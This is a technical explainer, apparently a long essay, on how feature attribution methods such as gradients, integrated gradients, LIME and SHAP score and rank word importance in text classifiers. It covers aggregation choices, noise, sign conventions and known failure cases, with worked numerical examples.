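# Reliability of feature attribution methods for ranking feature importance in text models

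## What attribution methods compute and how scores become a ranking

Feature attribution methods score each word of a text by how much it contributed to a machine learning model's output. Much of the literature calls them saliency or salience methods. They apply to text classifiers, which sort texts into classes such as "favourable review" and "unfavourable review", and to language models, which predict the next word. Sorting the words by score ranks them by importance, for a single text or a whole collection. The many variants often rank words differently for the same model and text.

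Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show how far the lists can diverge on one sentence of movie-review text. They ran four common methods on BERT, a neural network for text that Google released in 2018, after training it to tell positive from negative reviews. The word "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. The fourth method, LIME, also put it at the top. (The LIME result looks fragile. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, describe the same example with LIME's score in the middle.)

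A developer would want to know whether the model has learned to associate Eastwood's name with a verdict. That would be a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, because having Eastwood in a film doesn't make it good or bad. The developer cannot tell from these four sets of scores whether the sentence is evidence for or against this shortcut.

### Tokens, embeddings, logits and gradients

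Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Tedious" might become "ted" and "ious". For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, and each position in that list is one dimension. The model then does arithmetic on the embeddings to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, or for each possible next token in a language model. A last step converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. A classifier with only two classes can use a single logit, which is positive for one class and negative for the other.

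The gradient for one number in a token's embedding is the change in the logit divided by the size of a tiny change to that number. An embedding with several hundred dimensions has several hundred of these gradients, and one backward pass computes them for all tokens. The gradient describes the effect of changes only "in a small neighborhood around the input" (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018), so it may not predict the effect of a large change, such as removing the word.

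### Six methods

In the formulas below, $x$ is the sequence of embeddings, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $f(x)$ is the output under study, usually the logit of one class. The simplest method takes the length of the gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

This gradient norm measures how much a small change in the token's embedding would affect the output. The L2 norm is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and neither can be negative.

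Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the number in the same position of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Gradient times input gives the amount a token would add to the output if the gradient stayed the same down to an embedding of zeros. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) derive the gradient methods from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the model near $x$ with the linear function $\nabla f(x) \cdot x + b$. Gradient times input divides the first term, $\nabla f(x) \cdot x$, among the tokens.

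Gradients can shrink almost to zero once a model is close to certain, even for a token that did much to produce the certainty. Researchers call this saturation. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, the tutorial of an open-source program for inspecting models, there is no simple way to tell a saturated token from an irrelevant one. Integrated gradients is a remedy for this. It starts from a baseline $b$, a reference input that stands for "no information", moves in $m$ equal steps from the baseline to the real text, and averages the gradients met on the way:

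$$(x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

Integrated gradients scores each token by its share of the change in output between a baseline and the text. The usual baselines are the zero vector, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token that stands for a masked or unknown word. With a zero baseline and a single step, the formula reduces to gradient times input, as *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) points out.

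Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It runs the model with and without the token and takes the difference:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a classifier gives the sentence "that movie was not great, in fact it was terrible!" a 0.97 probability of being negative. Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.8, so "not" scores +0.17 for the negative class. Removing "great" raises it to 0.99, so "great" scores −0.02. One weakness, according to the slides, is that when two words each suffice for the prediction, removing either one alone may barely change the prediction. To remove a word, some researchers delete it, some set its embedding to zero and some replace it with a mask token.

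LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes many random subsets of words and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's answers. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which words a damaged copy $x_z$ keeps, and let $\pi(z)$ be a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME picks the scores $\phi_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2$$

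Each score is then the word's weight in the simple model that best imitates the original model near this text. The user has to choose how many altered copies of the text to make (Bastings and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 3,000) and what to put in place of the removed words.

SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide winnings among the members of a team. It adds the token to every possible subset $c$ of the other tokens and averages the gains:

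$$\phi_i = \sum_{c} \frac{|c|!\,(T-|c|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(c \cup \{i\}) - f(c)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and the fraction gives every order of adding tokens equal weight. For each token in a 20-token sentence, there are 524,288 subsets of the other tokens, so programs estimate the average by sampling or by solving a regression. *More Than Words* (2021) notes that with both SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores in a text add up to the model's score for the class. The sum is correct only if it includes the output for the empty or baseline text as a separate term.

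The gradient norm measures something different from the other five methods. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output, from saliency, which is the effect that the word actually present has on the prediction. Saliency in this sense is more plainly called contribution. If a model's output is ten times an input number and that number is zero, the sensitivity is ten and the contribution is zero. Gradients measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and integrated gradients aim to measure contribution. If "eastwood" ranks at the top by one measure and at the bottom by the other, both rankings may be correct because they measure different things, or one method may have failed, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

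### From raw numbers to a ranked list

A gradient has one number per embedding dimension, but a ranking needs one number per word, so the first step is to reduce each token's gradient to a single score. Earlier papers used the L1 norm, the L2 norm or the mean of the gradient's components, though positive and negative components cancel in the mean. Bastings and colleagues count six versions of the gradient score alone, because each of these three can use the gradient of the logit or of the probability. On BERT, they found the mean far worse than either norm.

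Gradient methods may split a word into pieces and score each one, such as "ted" and "ious" for "tedious", so the scores must be combined to rank whole words. Adding them suits methods whose scores are shares of a total. Averaging them or keeping the larger gives long and rare words less credit. LIME usually avoids this problem because it splits text at spaces and punctuation, but its word scores are then often not comparable with the other methods' token scores, as the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial notes.

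Sorting the scores gives a local ranking of the words in one text. A global ranking covers a whole data set. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) explain in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* that a global ranking is useful because going through highlighted examples one at a time is tedious and often infeasible, and single examples do not reveal general patterns. A global ranking needs a rule for merging all the occurrences of a word into one entry. For leave-one-out, Bastings and Filippova describe an existing rule that averages the change in output over every example in which the word was erased. *TopEx* (2023) adds up the absolute values of a word's scores and multiplies the sum by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the traditional sum, which favours common words. Dividing by the number of occurrences instead removes the effect of frequency.

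*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes the same choice for a method that marks words only as important or unimportant. For each class, it counts how often a word was marked important, $A^+$, and how often it appeared unmarked, $A^-$. One rule ranks words by $\sqrt{A^+}$ and another by $A^+/(A^+ + A^-)$. If one word is marked in 100 of 10,000 appearances and another in 4 of 4, the first rule scores them 10 and 2, while the second scores them 0.01 and 1, so the two rules rank the words in opposite order. Some other schemes also filter words. For example, *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021) merges integrated-gradients scores from several training runs into keyword lists for each class, then removes words that look spurious.

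The last step is to sort the words by score and keep the top $k$. Sorting by signed value puts the words that raised the output first and those that lowered it last, while sorting by absolute value ranks both together by magnitude. The gradient norm is never negative, so it allows only the second kind of sorting. Signs also depend on which class is being explained. In a two-class model with one logit, switching the class reverses every sign and therefore the signed ranking.

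### All the steps on a small example

In this example with invented numbers, a classifier scores the review "a tedious but moving film". It adds up the tokens' two-dimensional embeddings, ignoring their order, and takes the dot product of the sum with the weights (2, −1) to get a logit. A positive logit means a favourable review.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient norm (L2) | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
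| a | (0.1, 0.2) | 2.24 | 0.0 |
| ted | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2.24 | −1.5 |
| ious | (−0.2, 0.1) | 2.24 | −0.5 |
| but | (0.1, 0.4) | 2.24 | −0.2 |
| moving | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.24 | 1.7 |
| film | (0.3, 0.2) | 2.24 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to a logit of −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.475 that the review is favourable. The gradient is (2, −1) for all six tokens, so the gradient norm cannot rank them. Gradient times input does distinguish the tokens. For "moving", it is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7.

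The other four methods reproduce the last column exactly, provided that "absent" means a zero embedding and $f$ is the logit. Integrated gradients averages a gradient that is constant along the path. Leave-one-out drops one term from a sum. With SHAP, a token adds the same amount to the logit whatever subset it joins. LIME fits a weighted sum to a function that is already a weighted sum, though it needs enough damaged copies and no penalty on large weights to match it exactly.

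Adding the scores of its word pieces gives "tedious" −2.0. The local ranking by absolute value is then tedious, moving, film, but, a. Averaging the pieces instead would give "tedious" −1.0 and put "moving" first. Ranking by signed value for the favourable class gives moving, film, a, but, tedious, so a top-2 list includes "film" and omits "tedious", the word that counted most against that class.

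The methods can disagree under a different baseline. Suppose a missing word is replaced by a mask token with embedding (0.2, 0.1), which contributes 0.3 to the logit. Every method except gradient times input now measures each token against that 0.3, so the scores from those methods all drop by 0.3. The model and the signed order of the words stay the same, but in the absolute order "film" falls from third to last, because its score goes from 0.4 to 0.1 while the score of "but" goes from −0.2 to −0.5.

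Suppose we want a global ranking for a set of reviews in which "tedious" occurs 5 times, "moving" 10 times, "film" 40 times and "but" 60 times. The absolute scores add up to 17 for "moving", 16 for "film", 12 for "but" and 10 for "tedious". Dividing each sum by the word's number of occurrences moves "tedious" back to the top and "but" to the bottom. A word has the same score everywhere in this model, but in a real network its score varies with the surrounding words and can change sign, so the ranking can also depend on whether one averages signed or absolute scores.

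### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Rankings are often judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. A developer looking for shortcuts in a model needs faithfulness. Bastings and Filippova argue that plausibility is less useful for this purpose, since the model may not work the way people do. For example, an explanation that ranks "the" as the most important word in a film review looks implausible but may be faithful.

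The method that helps readers most may not be the most faithful to the model. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) compared methods by how well their top-ranked words served human readers, and integrated gradients came first on average on both of its data sets. When Bastings and colleagues tested the faithfulness of methods on BERT, the plain gradient norm did much better than integrated gradients. Readers can also take a wrong ranking from a faithful one, because they misread scores even when these are shown clearly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues coloured the words of 150 sentences with random importance scores, asked 50 crowd workers how important single words had been to the model, and collected 7,500 ratings. The workers rated short words lower and strongly emotional words higher, although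 the colours showed the importance directly. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

Stability is how little the ranking moves when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed or the sample of texts, or when the same model is retrained on the same data. It is the easiest of the three to measure but guarantees the least, because even an alphabetical ranking of the words is perfectly stable, though it has nothing to do with their importance.

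Faithfulness is hard to test because the correct attributions for an ordinary model are unknown. In the toy classifier, anyone can read each word's contribution off the weights. BERT has more than a hundred million interacting weights, so nobody can read off which words it relied on. The developer usually doesn't know beforehand which shortcuts the training data contained either. Researchers have therefore compared attributions against substitutes for the correct answer. Bastings and colleagues list several, including human judgements, gradients, the model's internal representations, simpler surrogate models, and the change in probability after removing words. These substitutes led to conflicting recommendations about which method to use. Some are also closely related to the methods being tested, so a method can score well because it resembles the substitute.

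There may be no single correct ranking, even in principle. In "not great", the negative meaning depends on both words together, so any division of the credit between them is partly a convention. Leave-one-out and SHAP divide it differently, and each follows its own definition. Bastings and Filippova concede that a set of per-token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

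## What signed and absolute averages measure

Suppose a word occurs $n$ times in a data set and gets the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The signed mean, its absolute value and the mean absolute attribution are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad\quad |\bar{s}| = \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\Big| \qquad\quad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |s_j|$$

The signed mean $\bar{s}$ keeps the direction of the effect. Its absolute value $|\bar{s}|$ drops the sign after averaging, and $A$ drops the signs before averaging.

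$|\bar{s}|$ can never be larger than $A$. To see why, let $P$ be the sum of the word's positive scores divided by $n$, and $N$ the sum of the sizes of its negative scores divided by $n$. The signed mean is $P - N$ and the mean absolute attribution is $P + N$, so the gap is

$$A - |\bar{s}| = (P + N) - |P - N| = 2\min(P, N)$$

The gap is zero only if $P$ or $N$ is zero, which means the word never pushes the output both up and down. Otherwise, the gap grows with how often and how strongly the word pushes against its usual direction. One reversal of size 1 widens the gap as much as ten of size 0.1.

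Here are three words with invented scores from four reviews each, explained for the favourable class:

| Word | Scores | Signed mean | Its absolute value | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | +0.6, −0.6, +0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| slow | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, +0.1 | −0.275 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| superb | +0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Mean absolute attribution ranks "but" first and "superb" last. The absolute value of the signed mean gives exactly the reverse order.

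### Cancellation

The zero for "but" is an accurate average, though it summarizes the word's effect poorly. The word prepares for praise in "slow but moving" and for criticism in "pretty but empty", so a model could rely on it heavily in both and still give it a signed mean of zero. *φ-Table* (2025) makes the general point about SHAP that a feature can matter for prediction through interactions without having a stable positive or negative effect. The mean absolute attribution finds such features but gives no direction for them.

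Squaring the scores also removes their signs. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP as the two most common global measures. *CIMLA* (2023) uses the square root of mean squared SHAP because it equals the absolute value of a feature's coefficient in a linear model with independent features scaled to unit variance. The mean square equals the square of the signed mean plus the variance of the scores, so both consistent and variable effects increase it. It gives more weight to rare large scores than the mean absolute attribution does. A word that scores 2 in one review and 0 in nine others has a mean absolute attribution of 0.2, below "superb" at 0.3, but its root mean square is 0.63, which puts it well above "superb".

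Effects can also cancel within a single score, before any averaging over texts. According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), a SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of every interaction, and these can have opposite signs. Suppose a classifier gives a logit of 0 to an empty text, +2 to "great", −1 to "not" and −3 to "not great". SHAP averages what "great" contributes in each order. It contributes +2 when added to the empty text and −2 when added to "not", so its score is 0, even though removing "great" from "not great" moves the logit from −3 to −1. No average of these scores over texts can recover this effect, because the score is already 0 in the single text. The paper proposes taking absolute values of the separate parts first, which would give "great" a score of 4 in this example, but this requires estimating the interactions.

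### The noise floor

Dropping the signs has a cost when the scores are noisy. Suppose a word has no effect at all, and its scores are random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average of their absolute values is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8 \times 0.2 \approx 0.16$$

The useless word's mean absolute attribution stays close to 0.16 however many occurrences are averaged, so by this measure it outranks a word with a real, steady effect of 0.1. Its signed mean shrinks toward zero, with a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 after 100 occurrences and 0.002 after 10,000.

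Attributions for words with a real effect are usually noisy too. If the word with the effect of 0.1 also has errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, its mean absolute attribution is about 0.18, compared with 0.16 for the other word. A small difference in noise level between the two words would then be enough to reverse their ranking.

Some of the noise in SHAP and LIME scores is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of damaged copies grows. Using four times as many copies per text halves the standard deviation and lowers the floor from 0.16 to 0.08. Adding more texts does not lower the floor. With a fixed amount of computation, a user who wants a mean absolute ranking should therefore consider using more of it on each text, while a user who wants a signed ranking can use most of it to add texts.

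The other source is a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports a simulation in which no predictor was related to the outcome, yet SHAP gave high scores to the continuous variable and to variables with many categories. The bias remained in a second simulation, where one predictor was informative. Both simulations used decision trees on tabular data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text. An overfitted tree does use the uninformative variables, so the scores may correctly describe what the model relied on, even though they misrepresent what predicts the outcome.

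People who use SHAP to choose features mostly care about the second question, and they have tried several corrections. *LLpowershap* (2024) adds five columns of pure noise to the data, which gives a measured floor to compare the real features with. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) penalises features whose apparent importance is unstable, and describes an earlier method that shrinks scores when they disagree with scores from held-out data. Whitehouse and colleagues work on the statistics. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and they show that plugging a fitted model into the formula and averaging leaves a bias that ordinary confidence intervals cannot handle. Their solution replaces the kink with a smooth curve and corrects the bias. (Confidence intervals for the ranks themselves belong with the stability tests.)

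Noise also distorts the signed mean for rare words. For a useless word that occurs four times, the standard error is 0.1. Among 1,000 such words, about 45 would have a signed mean larger than 0.2 in size by chance, and all of them would outrank the real effect of 0.1. A vocabulary contains many rare words, so a signed ranking without a minimum count can fill up with them. A word that occurs only once gets the same magnitude from both averages, so it looks perfectly consistent.

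### Signs depend on the explained output

A signed mean needs all its scores to refer to the same output. SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a tutorial for the software package of that name, shows what happens otherwise. The model sorts short texts into six emotions, and in one text about feeling humiliated, the word "humiliated" gets these scores:

| Explained class | Score of "humiliated" (probability) |
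|---|---|
| sadness | +0.855 |
| joy | −0.395 |
| anger | −0.199 |
| surprise | −0.105 |
| fear | −0.080 |
| love | −0.076 |

The six scores add up to zero because the six probabilities always add up to 1. If a word raises the probability of one class, it lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount. Averaging over all the classes would therefore give every word in every text a signed mean of zero.

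Signed scores for different outputs are easy to average by mistake, because many tools explain the class that the model predicted, which differs from text to text. Suppose that in a two-class model, "excellent" adds 0.4 to the favourable logit every time it occurs. In a review that the model calls unfavourable ("an excellent cast in a dreadful film"), explaining the predicted class gives "excellent" a score of −0.4. If half the reviews that contain the word get an unfavourable prediction, its signed mean is zero. If a tenth do, the signed mean is 0.32. The word's effect on the favourable logit is the same in every review, and the sign changes only because the explained class does.

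Explaining one fixed class removes the problem, and the signed mean of "excellent" returns to 0.4. SHAP's tutorial does this for its summary plot, averaging only the scores for "joy" over three sentences, a sample it describes as too small. In a two-class model with one logit, the mean absolute attribution is the same whichever class is explained, because switching the class only flips the sign. With six classes, it can depend on the class. For example, "humiliated" has an absolute attribution of 0.855 for sadness and 0.076 for love. Language models make averaging harder still, because the explained output is usually the next token, and a data set may contain thousands of different ones. A signed average over them means little unless one fixes an output or a contrast between two outputs.

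Choosing to compute attributions for each review's predicted class can be reasonable. The signed mean then measures how much a word supports the model's decisions, whether favourable or unfavourable, so "excellent" and "dreadful" can both rank near the top. The ranking is therefore not a list of words that make a review look favourable.

The scale of the output can also change the sign. In the same text, the word "feel" scores −0.004 for sadness when SHAP explains the probability and +0.201 when it explains the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for that class. Absolute averages depend on the scale too. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) simulated a million samples for a model that is linear in the log-odds, with one feature two or five times as important as another on that scale. The ratio of the two importances changed when the explained output was the probability or the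 final yes-or-no decision. For probabilities, it stayed the same only when the log-odds varied little from sample to sample.

### Frequency, and which texts count

Summed scores favour common words, a problem noted in SHAP's documentation. SHAP's *text plot*, a tutorial on film reviews, sums each token's absolute scores over ten reviews. The token "a" ranks as very important, partly because it had some effect and partly because it appears so often. Using each token's largest absolute score instead produces a different chart.

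Summing absolute scores also accumulates noise. A useless word with the noise above and 10,000 occurrences reaches a total of about 1,600, while a word with a large, steady effect of 1.5 and 500 occurrences reaches 750. When signed scores are summed, the noise mostly cancels, and the useless word's total is typically around 20 or less. A ranking of words by summed absolute scores is therefore least reliable at the top, where the most common words appear.

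To save computation, the tutorial's software often scores a long stretch of text as one unit and then divides the score equally among its tokens. Each token in one 82-token passage with a score of 1.306 gets about 0.016, whatever it contributed, and frequent words receive many such shares.

The average also depends on whether it covers all texts or only those that contain the word. In the package's example of a linear classifier on word counts, a word's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value in this text and its average value, so absent words get scores too. Suppose a word has coefficient 2 and occurs in one review in ten. It scores +1.8 where it is present and −0.2 where it is absent. Its signed mean is 1.8 over the reviews that contain it but exactly zero over all reviews, as it is for every word in every such model. The zero mean is probably one reason why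 people who work with tables, where every row has a value in every column, nearly always take absolute values. For text, one can average over occurrences instead, which makes the signed mean informative.

### A mean absolute SHAP of zero for a feature that matters

The noise floor makes useless features look important. Mean absolute scores should be less prone to the opposite error, giving an important feature a small score, because absolute values can't cancel. Developers rely on this when they remove the features with the lowest mean absolute scores. *MinShap* (2026) notes that choosing features this way generally lacks formal statistical guarantees, and Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the usual procedure can fail completely.

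One counterexample uses a function of two features, with data on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, so its mean absolute SHAP value is also zero. Yet the function changes with the first feature on the ring.

A smaller version with nine cells shows how this is possible. Brackets mark outputs for combinations that never occur in the data. The other four combinations are equally common.

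| | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 | Feature 2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 1 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| Feature 1 = 2 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| Feature 1 = 3 | (3) | −1 | (3) |

In the data, feature 1 alone determines the output, which is 1, 0 or −1. The most common form of SHAP fills in an absent feature with values drawn from that feature's own distribution, ignoring the other feature. For the cell in the top row with output 1, adding feature 1 first means averaging the top row, which gives −3/4 + 1/2 − 3/4 = −1. The overall average is 0, so feature 1 contributes −1. Adding it second moves the output from the middle column's average, 0, to 1, so it contributes +1. These contributions cancel, and feature 1's score is zero. The same happens in the other three cells, so feature 2 gets all the credit even though it isn't needed to determine the output.

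SHAP evaluates the model on feature combinations that never occur, and the outputs there can offset the outputs on combinations that do occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find their examples. This works because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. The examples show that the usual procedure has no guarantee. They don't show how often this offsetting happens in ordinary trained models, though training does little to constrain a model's behaviour away from its training data.

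Their first theorem restores the guarantee by including more points. It states that a function ignores a feature on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there. The extended support contains every combination of the features' individual values, which in the small example is all nine cells. The SHAP value of feature 1 is ±2 in the four corners, which reveals the function's dependence on it.

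The proof splits a SHAP value into two averages, one over predictions that include the feature and one over predictions that leave it out. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal. The second doesn't depend on the feature, so the first can't either. Most of the proof then shows that inverting the first average recovers the original function and can't reintroduce the feature. The original function therefore doesn't depend on the feature.

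A second theorem covers small scores rather than zeros. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\epsilon$. A third theorem gives nearly the same bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values, whether or not its estimates are accurate.

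The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before running KernelSHAP, then average the absolute scores over the shuffled rows. The paper suggests this for people who already use SHAP to remove features, but doesn't recommend it as a first choice because better methods exist.

#### What shuffling would mean for text

The remedy assumes that each feature is a column, but text has no fixed columns. The third token is "but" in one review and "film" in another, and reviews differ in length.

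One could treat each position as a column and shuffle the tokens at each position across reviews. A low score would then justify ignoring, for example, the third token of every review, but it would not measure the importance of a word such as "but". One could instead give every vocabulary word a column that records whether the word is present, and shuffle those columns. This works for a classifier on word counts, where the theorems apply directly, but BERT takes words in order, and the shuffled columns don't specify an order. Texts from a template with fixed slots, such as a form letter, would fit the theorems well, but few data sets look like that.

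Even where one can define columns, the bound is weak for text. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, always guessing the average output gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$. That threshold is 0.0006 for 20 positions and one in a million for 500. The error is also averaged over shuffled texts, nearly all of which are incoherent, so it provides very little information about real reviews.

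SHAP tools for text usually replace missing words with a mask token instead of words from other reviews, and the theorems don't cover masking. The danger is the same, though, because a half-masked review is also unlike the training data, and the model's output on it can obscure a real dependence on a word or suggest a false one. Until someone proves a version of the theorems for text, a low mean absolute SHAP value is weak evidence that a word is irrelevant. Removing the word and seeing how the output changes is a more direct check.

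### Importance measured by loss

All the averages so far describe how words move the output. None of them takes account of whether the output moved in the right direction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose SAGE, which applies the Shapley rule to the model's loss, a number that is large when predictions are bad. The value of a set of features $S$ is the drop in average loss from using them:

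$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average prediction and $f_S$ is its prediction when it has only the features in $S$. Covert and colleagues show that a feature's SAGE value equals the plain average, over all examples, of its SHAP value for the loss. SAGE is therefore a signed mean. Cancellation is desirable here because a feature that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half contributes nothing to accuracy. The sign also has the same meaning for every class.

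Suppose the word "eastwood" raises the favourable logit from 0 to 0.5 in every review that contains it. Its signed mean and its mean absolute attribution are both 0.5. If 90% of those reviews are favourable in the training data, the word lowers the average log loss from 0.693 to 0.524, a contribution of +0.169. If only half are favourable in new data, the word raises the loss to 0.724, a contribution of −0.031. The change in loss shows that using the word no longer helps the model, which the two averages can't show because they are still 0.5. Covert and colleagues ran a test of this kind on bank marketing data. When they changed how one column was encoded, for example by adding one to the month, that column's SAGE value dropped sharply.

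Unlike mean absolute SHAP, SAGE needs correct answers for the examples. The SAGE paper measured how well the total importance of a set of features tracked the performance of models retrained on that set. SAGE came first or close to it on all five data sets, but the paper compared it with permutation tests, ablation and similar methods, not with mean absolute SHAP. A SAGE value also does not prove that the model uses a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley-based scores can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature correlates with one that matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using any global Shapley score as a rule for selecting features without checking that it fits the purpose.

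### Choosing between them

The signed mean measures whether a word pushes a class's score up or down, and how far, on average. It works best when the class is fixed, the words occur often, and the goal is to find steady effects. A shortcut like "eastwood" has a steady effect if the model has learned that the name means a good film. The signed mean is also the right average for keyword lists, because a word that raises a class's score in some texts and lowers it in others doesn't belong on the list for either class.

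The mean absolute attribution measures how much a word moves the output, regardless of direction. It works best with precise scores and with words like "but" and "not", whose effect depends on context. It suits a first screening, where missing a word is worse than checking one too many. It is a bad guide for words with scores near the noise floor, which include most of the words in a long ranking.

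The absolute value of the signed mean measures how strong a word's consistent effect is. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, rank features both by this and by the mean absolute attribution, cut each list where the scores level off, and keep only the features that survive both cuts. On real time-series data, this removed 80–90% of the input while accuracy stayed comparable. This method protects against noise, though it would also discard the word "but". The masking experiments are needed to tell whether signed or absolute scores do better on text models.

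Dividing the absolute value of the signed mean by the mean absolute attribution gives 1 for "superb", about 0.85 for "slow" and 0 for "but". A low ratio can mean that a word's effect changes sign between texts or that its scores are only noise. With a sampling method such as LIME, scoring the same texts again with a different random seed would help to tell these apart, because the scores of "but" would keep the same signs in the same reviews and those of a noise word would not. This check does not work for gradient times input, which gives the same scores on every run.

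## Why gradient times input can give wrong scores

The first-order Taylor expansion behind gradient times input takes the slope at the real text $x$ and extends it in a straight line all the way to the zero vector:

$$f(0) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(0 - x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) - f(0) \approx \sum_i \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

The sum on the right adds up the tokens' scores. If only $x_i$ goes to zero, the same expansion gives $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$ as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. This score therefore estimates both the token's share of the joint change and the effect of removing that token alone.

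Both estimates are exact for a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, such as the toy classifier in the first section, and the scores then add up to the output. With an offset, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, each score is still the exact effect of removing the token, but the total is $f(x) - b$ and the offset belongs to no token. For other functions, the next term of the expansion gives an idea of the error:

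$$f(x) - f(0) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top} H x + \dots$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance, which is large here because the estimate extends from a real word's embedding to a vector of zeros.

### Saturation

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 0.9$, gradient times input gives a score of 0.9, which is exactly how much the output has risen from its value at $x = 0$. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, so the score drops to 0, although the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

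Gradient times input can rank a less important feature first. For example, if the output is $f(x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$, where $f(2) = 1$ and $f'(2) = 0$, then at (2, 1) the scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for $x_2$. The method ranks $x_2$ first, although $x_1$ contributes ten times as much to the output.

In a two-class model, saturation in the last step, the conversion of the logit to a probability $p$, does not change a local ranking, which orders the tokens within one text. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$, so every token's score is multiplied by the same factor. Saturation does distort a global ranking, which averages scores across texts, because the factor differs between texts. It is 0.25 for a text with $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 for one with $p = 0.99$, so the uncertain text counts about 25 times as much in the average. Explaining the logit instead of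 the probability removes this problem, but not saturation deeper in the network, which affects some tokens and not others.

### Products and Euler's theorem

For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so gradient times input gives each input a score of 1. Each score is the correct leave-one-out effect, because setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. But the scores are wrong as shares of the output, because they add up to 2 and the output is only 1.

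A theorem of Euler's gives the size of the excess. Suppose that multiplying all inputs by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, so $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$. Such a function has degree $k$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot x = k\, f(x)$$

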